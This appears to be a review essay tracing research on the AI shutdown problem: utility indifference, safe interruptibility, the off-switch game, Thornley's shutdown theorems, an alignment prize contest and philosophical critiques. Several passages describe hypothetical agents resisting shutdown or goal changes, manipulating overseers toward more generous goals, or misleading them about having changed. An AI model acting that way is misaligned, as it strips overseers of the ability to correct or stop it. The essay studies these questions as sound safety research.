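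Holtman considers the technical problem mostly solved. One of the papers he lists works out Armstrong's indifference methods in enough detail to implement them, with proofs. Another, his own *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, builds equivalent agents in a way he finds easier to understand. He attributes the 2015 failure to Soares and colleagues using a conditional probability where they needed a counterfactual. Taylor's causal indifference corrects this in much the same way.

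Holtman thinks the open problem is the political one of making companies use these methods, even when the methods reduce profits or the people in charge are careless.

Other commenters weren't convinced. One thought Holtman might well have solved a toy version of the problem, but doubted this would help with real systems, because developers train their models and can't simply write down a utility function for them. Holtman conceded that until very capable AI exists, people can only speculate about how hard it will be to make it corrigible. He was optimistic partly because he expected regulators to ban the most dangerous designs.

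I think "mostly solved" is too strong even for the toy version, since Carey and Everitt still needed extra assumptions to make causal indifference safe. But Holtman is right that the 2015 paper doesn't rule out a solution.

### Two fates for the same idea

Holtman describes safe interruptibility as a reinterpretation of Armstrong's indifference methods. This is plausible, since Armstrong co-wrote both papers. Holtman adds that the title and presentation of *Safely Interruptible Agents* play down its connection with corrigibility, and that the paper never discusses how to build the interruption mechanism.

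The two versions attracted different kinds of follow-up. In a 2018 review of research on the safety of human-level AI, Everitt and colleagues compared several institutions' research agendas. They credited the corrigibility problem to Soares and colleagues and connected it with safe interruptibility, which DeepMind had included in a 2017 collection of safety problems. DeepMind thus took up the idea in a form that applied to learning algorithms its researchers already used. Thornley's team later trained its agents in gridworlds, a type of test that Thorstad traces to the same DeepMind collection.

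Utility indifference mainly attracted people who wanted to repair it or borrow from it, including Carey, Taylor and Holtman. Nobody seems to have documented why it was received differently from safe interruptibility, but I suspect the reason is practical. A machine learning researcher can check whether Q-learning is safely interruptible, but to use utility indifference she would first need a utility function for shutting down safely, which Soares and colleagues thought would be hard to write.

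### The off-switch game among AI researchers

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the off-switch game to argue that a machine unsure of its objective is a useful generalisation of the rational agent of AI textbooks. They built the game on the general template of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which the same four authors had published at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The game therefore reached AI researchers as part of a larger programme on assistance games, in which letting people switch a machine off is one benefit among several.

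Russell presented the programme to a general audience in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which, according to Holtman, covers the method used in the off-switch game.

Some early criticism came from people who accepted the general approach. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg and colleagues object that the original analysis is "not fully game-theoretic" because it treats the human as an irrational player. They also call its assumptions about the robot's belief and the human's errors unrealistic. They respond by making the model more general. They don't consider what happens when the robot's beliefs about human values are wrong, the question Carey took up.

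Critch, who worked at Russell's centre in Berkeley, and Krueger treated shutdown and the learning of preferences as separate topics in their 2020 agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. The agenda sets out 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction. It puts "preference learning" under instructing a machine and "generalizable shutdown and handoff" under controlling one. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a robot leaves its switch alone *because* it is still learning what the human prefers. The separate headings allow for shutdown methods that don't depend on this argument, though they don't mean that Critch and Krueger rejected it.

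Critch and Krueger also question whether it is enough to study one person delegating to one machine, as the off-switch game does. One of their later research directions concerns ways for several people to share control over whether a system runs. If the robot has two owners and only one wants the old papers thrown out, the game has no rule for whose press of the switch should count.

### Whether Carey's warning travelled with the game

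Later discussions of the game don't consistently mention Carey's warning about faulty reward functions and priors.

Thorstad calls cooperative inverse reinforcement learning "one standard solution to the shutdown problem" and relies on it for part of his reply to Thornley. A footnote refers readers to Neth for criticism, but the paper doesn't cite Carey. Neth's main objections concern how the robot reasons and whether it hears the human correctly, so a reader who follows the footnote may not learn what a sign error can do.

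Holtman mentions a different drawback, that the agent becomes less corrigible as it learns more. He says that researchers, including those who proposed the method, therefore don't generally regard it as a full solution for very capable AI. He suggests limiting how much the agent can learn, which would preserve some uncertainty but wouldn't help a robot with Carey's sign error.

When Holtman wrote this, he knew of very little work that followed up the game. More has appeared since, including the papers by Garber and colleagues and by Benavoli and colleagues. In a July 2023 comment on Akash's post *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023), Carey argued that corrigibility isn't quite what people need for a guarantee of safety, and recommended shutdown instructability, a notion he had developed with Everitt.

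These documents show that someone can read a careful discussion of the game in 2026 without coming across the problem of a misspecified reward, but there are too few of them to show how most AI researchers understand the game.

### A contest for the shutdown problem

The contest asked entrants to explain how their ideas dealt with the difficulties raised in *Corrigibility*. The organisers said they knew of only a handful of serious attempts at the corrigibility problem and a related one. They especially wanted entries from newcomers to the field. Soares was one of the four senior judges.

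Some machine learning researchers disliked the prize arrangement. A commenter named Jan counted the judges' first-author papers at top machine learning conferences and found that the four judges had one paper between them. He guessed that more than 60% of the people in his lab would react badly and might conclude, for example, that the people worried about alignment were rich and knew nothing about machine learning. Sam Bowman, another machine learning researcher, agreed that the large prizes, subjective criteria and small circle of judges would look suspicious to established researchers, even if the judging was fair.

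The organisers replied that they had chosen people who had thought hard about these particular problems. They said Soares had more than 500 citations and an h-index of 12, meaning that 12 of his papers had at least 12 citations each. They added that the machine learning researchers they had consulted beforehand hadn't found the contest especially odd.

Jan and Bowman were reacting to the contest, and neither discussed a theorem. But if Jan guessed right about his colleagues, some researchers would have dismissed this work because of who was judging it, before looking at the mathematics.

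*Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* lists seven main prizes from 118 submissions. Four of them, worth $39,000 in all, went to work on corrigibility.

Thornley won the largest prize, $16,000. His entry contained two theorems, one fewer than the published paper, and an early version of the proposal that became POST. It also listed weaknesses, including the difficulty of training an agent not to "manage the news". Soares called the entry "a great start" and praised Thornley for breaking the problem into finer assumptions and arguing about which ones designers could weaken. He wanted it to be more concise and to explore in much more depth what happens when an agent violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, which include completeness.

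Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for the proof that sane betting conflicts with weak indifference to shutdown. Stated in full, the two conditions are:

- **Sane bets.** If two actions carry the same chance of a press, the agent prefers the one with the higher average value.
- **Weak indifference.** If one action is better than another both when someone presses the button and when nobody does, the agent prefers it, whatever it does to the chance of a press.

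Snyder's proof uses a choice among four actions. These numbers aren't his, but they show how such a choice works:

| Action | Chance of a press | Value if pressed | Value if not pressed | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| B | 90% | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |
| C | 10% | −1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| D | 10% | 4 | 1 | 1.3 |

The first condition makes the agent prefer A to B and C to D. The second makes it prefer B to C, because 0 > −1 and 3 > 2, and D to A, because 4 > 3 and 1 > 0. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, so its preferences are circular, like those of Omohundro's traveller.

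Soares expected the result to be useful for testing proposals, since one can ask which condition each proposal gives up and why. He added that impossibility results have often shown researchers a way forward by clarifying the main constraints. So Holtman, who complains that people exaggerate the difficulty, may disagree with Soares less about the mathematics than about the purpose of a negative result.

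The other two prizes were $6,000 each. One went to Ethan Perez and three colleagues, who used language models to write 154 sets of test questions for other language models. Some of the questions were about being shut down.

Elliot Nelson's entry was closer to the off-switch game. He proposed letting people shut an agent down, correct its beliefs, and put it back to work. An agent that was unsure of its true objective might then value shutdown as a way to get better beliefs, and might even accept some loss of ability in exchange. An agent that was certain of its objective could gain only better abilities from being shut down. Richard Ngo, one of the judges, called this a step towards describing incentives that persist while people modify an agent and redeploy it. But the agent has to trust the people who change its beliefs, and Nelson acknowledged that it might lose that trust or mislead them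 into thinking it had changed.

### Thornley's appeal to philosophers

Thornley first called his paper *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems* and later changed the subtitle to describe the problem as a puzzle for decision theorists. He says he wrote it partly to interest academic philosophers in AI alignment. He expects a solution to consist of conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that agents meeting them can be shut down, and a way of training agents to meet them. Philosophers have experience with the first two, and he wants them to work with machine learning engineers on the third.

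Thornley published the theorems in a philosophy journal and, with several co-authors, published the first training experiments in a machine learning journal.

The volume of *Philosophical Studies* that contains Thornley's theorems also contains Neth's objections to the off-switch game, Goldstein and Robinson's proposal for shutdown-seeking AI, and papers on whether most goals give an agent a reason to preserve itself. This shows that other philosophers are interested in the subject, but not that Thornley caused their interest. Some of them were already working on related questions, and Neth and Thornley were responding to different models.

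Philosophers read the 2015 paper too. Goldstein wrote a draft on corrigibility during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. He defines a corrigible AI as one that lets people change its goals, and he adapts a theory by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew about choices that will change what you want. Under this theory, an agent considers the values it may come to have as well as those it has now.

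In Goldstein's example, an AI that values paperclips has already made 500. It can keep its goal and make 500 more, or let people give it a new goal under which each staple is worth 10, and then make 500 staples. By its present values, keeping the goal is worth 1,000 and changing it is worth 500, so an ordinary maximiser refuses the change. By its future values, changing the goal is worth 5,000. An AI that weights both sets of values equally accepts the change, because it is worth (500 + 5,000) ÷ 2 = 2,750, which is more than 1,000.

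Goldstein himself acknowledges that the AI now has a reason to manipulate people into giving it a more generous goal. This problem is much like that of the robot that breaks a vase because the reward for shutting down is too high. One of his remedies is to give less weight to unusually generous future values, and he looks to utility indifference for a way to set the weights precisely.

In this example, the AI is indifferent to the change when its future values get exactly one ninth of the weight, since 500 × 8/9 + 5,000 × 1/9 = 1,000. It favors the change if they get more weight and resists it if they get less. The weight would have to change whenever the number of staples did, so this approach seems to bring back the unstable balance that Soares and colleagues found. Goldstein still thinks his framework has an advantage over utility indifference, which he considers piecemeal. Utility indifference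 can make an agent indifferent about one particular goal, such as being shut down, but corrigibility also covers other changes.

### Arguing for the risk and solving the problem

Thorstad distinguishes two bodies of work on the shutdown problem. Writers in the *risk strand* use the problem to argue that AI threatens humanity's survival, while those in the *alignment strand* try to solve it. Writers in the risk strand need the problem to answer an obvious objection to their warnings, that people could turn a dangerous system off. They reply that it is difficult to design a competent agent that people could reliably turn off, even when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

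An author can contribute to both the risk and alignment strands. Thorstad puts Russell's *Human Compatible* in the risk strand and the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell co-wrote, in the alignment strand. Thorstad also lists the off-switch game and *Safely Interruptible Agents* among formal work that people use to argue that the problem is not so difficult. Thornley's theorems are part of the case that the problem is difficult, and the training experiments that came out of them are attempts at a solution.

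The distinction matters because people in each strand use the same theorem for a different purpose. Someone looking for a solution can treat it as a list of conditions to break, and it is useful if it rules out even a few designs. Someone arguing that AI may destroy humanity needs to show that real systems are likely to meet the conditions when the stakes are that high. Thorstad objects mainly to the second use. He adds that if the case for difficulty is weaker than people think, projects to reduce existential risk may be less attractive to philanthropists and policymakers.

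He applies the same test to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023), which starts from training instead of preferences. They suppose an agent learns a reward function that makes it behave perfectly in every state it met during training. Training doesn't restrict the rewards this function assigns in states the agent never met, so they treat all the functions consistent with training as equally likely.

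Now suppose the agent is in a new state, where it can shut down or go on to other new states, at least one of which it can keep returning to. If shutting down is best under some reward function, swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for the state it can return to means that shutting down is no longer best, provided the agent is patient enough. Each function that favours shutdown therefore has an equally likely counterpart that doesn't, so the chance that the agent shuts down is at most one half. With more states to return to, the chance can be as low as you like.

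Thorstad accepts the theorem but rejects the assumption that all the functions are equally likely. He imagines someone who finds an unattended albino snake for the first time. If she has learned not to steal other animals, she will probably leave this one alone, and it makes no difference that she could use it to scare children. He argues that current AI systems likewise learn general features of situations, such as what counts as theft, and usually apply them to new cases.

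This seems right as a criticism of the equal chances, but it doesn't show that a system will generalise correctly about shutdown. Thornley's worry that an agent might learn to avoid only particular tricks doesn't depend on equal chances.

### What each group counts as a result

| | Off-switch game | Utility indifference | Shutdown theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What its authors offered as a result | An incentive in a game that readers can solve for themselves | A design that fails, with a proof of how it fails | A set of conditions that together lead to interference |
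| What they hoped to establish | Uncertainty about goals makes machines safer | The problem is open and worth working on | At least one ordinary condition has to go |
| What later readers questioned | The form of the robot's beliefs (Wängberg and colleagues), whether they are correct (Carey), whether the robot would value learning (Neth) | The use of conditional probability (Holtman), whether indifference is too piecemeal (Goldstein) | Whether the agent has heard a request to stop, and whether it cares (Thorstad) |

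Most of these readers questioned assumptions that their own training had prepared them to notice. Wängberg and colleagues wanted a more general game, and Neth, a philosopher, examined how the robot reasons. The commenter who doubted Holtman's solution asked how anyone would get a utility function into a trained model. Thorstad, also a philosopher, is an exception because he mainly asks whether the situation in Thornley's theorem resembles a real emergency.

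Thornley and Thorstad are closer on one practical point than their arguments suggest. Thorstad says that current training may give systems little experience of shutdown requests or catastrophic risks, and credits Thornley with suggesting that more experience of both would make them safer. He considers such proposals "well-taken", although he doesn't think Krakovna and Kramar's theorem supports them.
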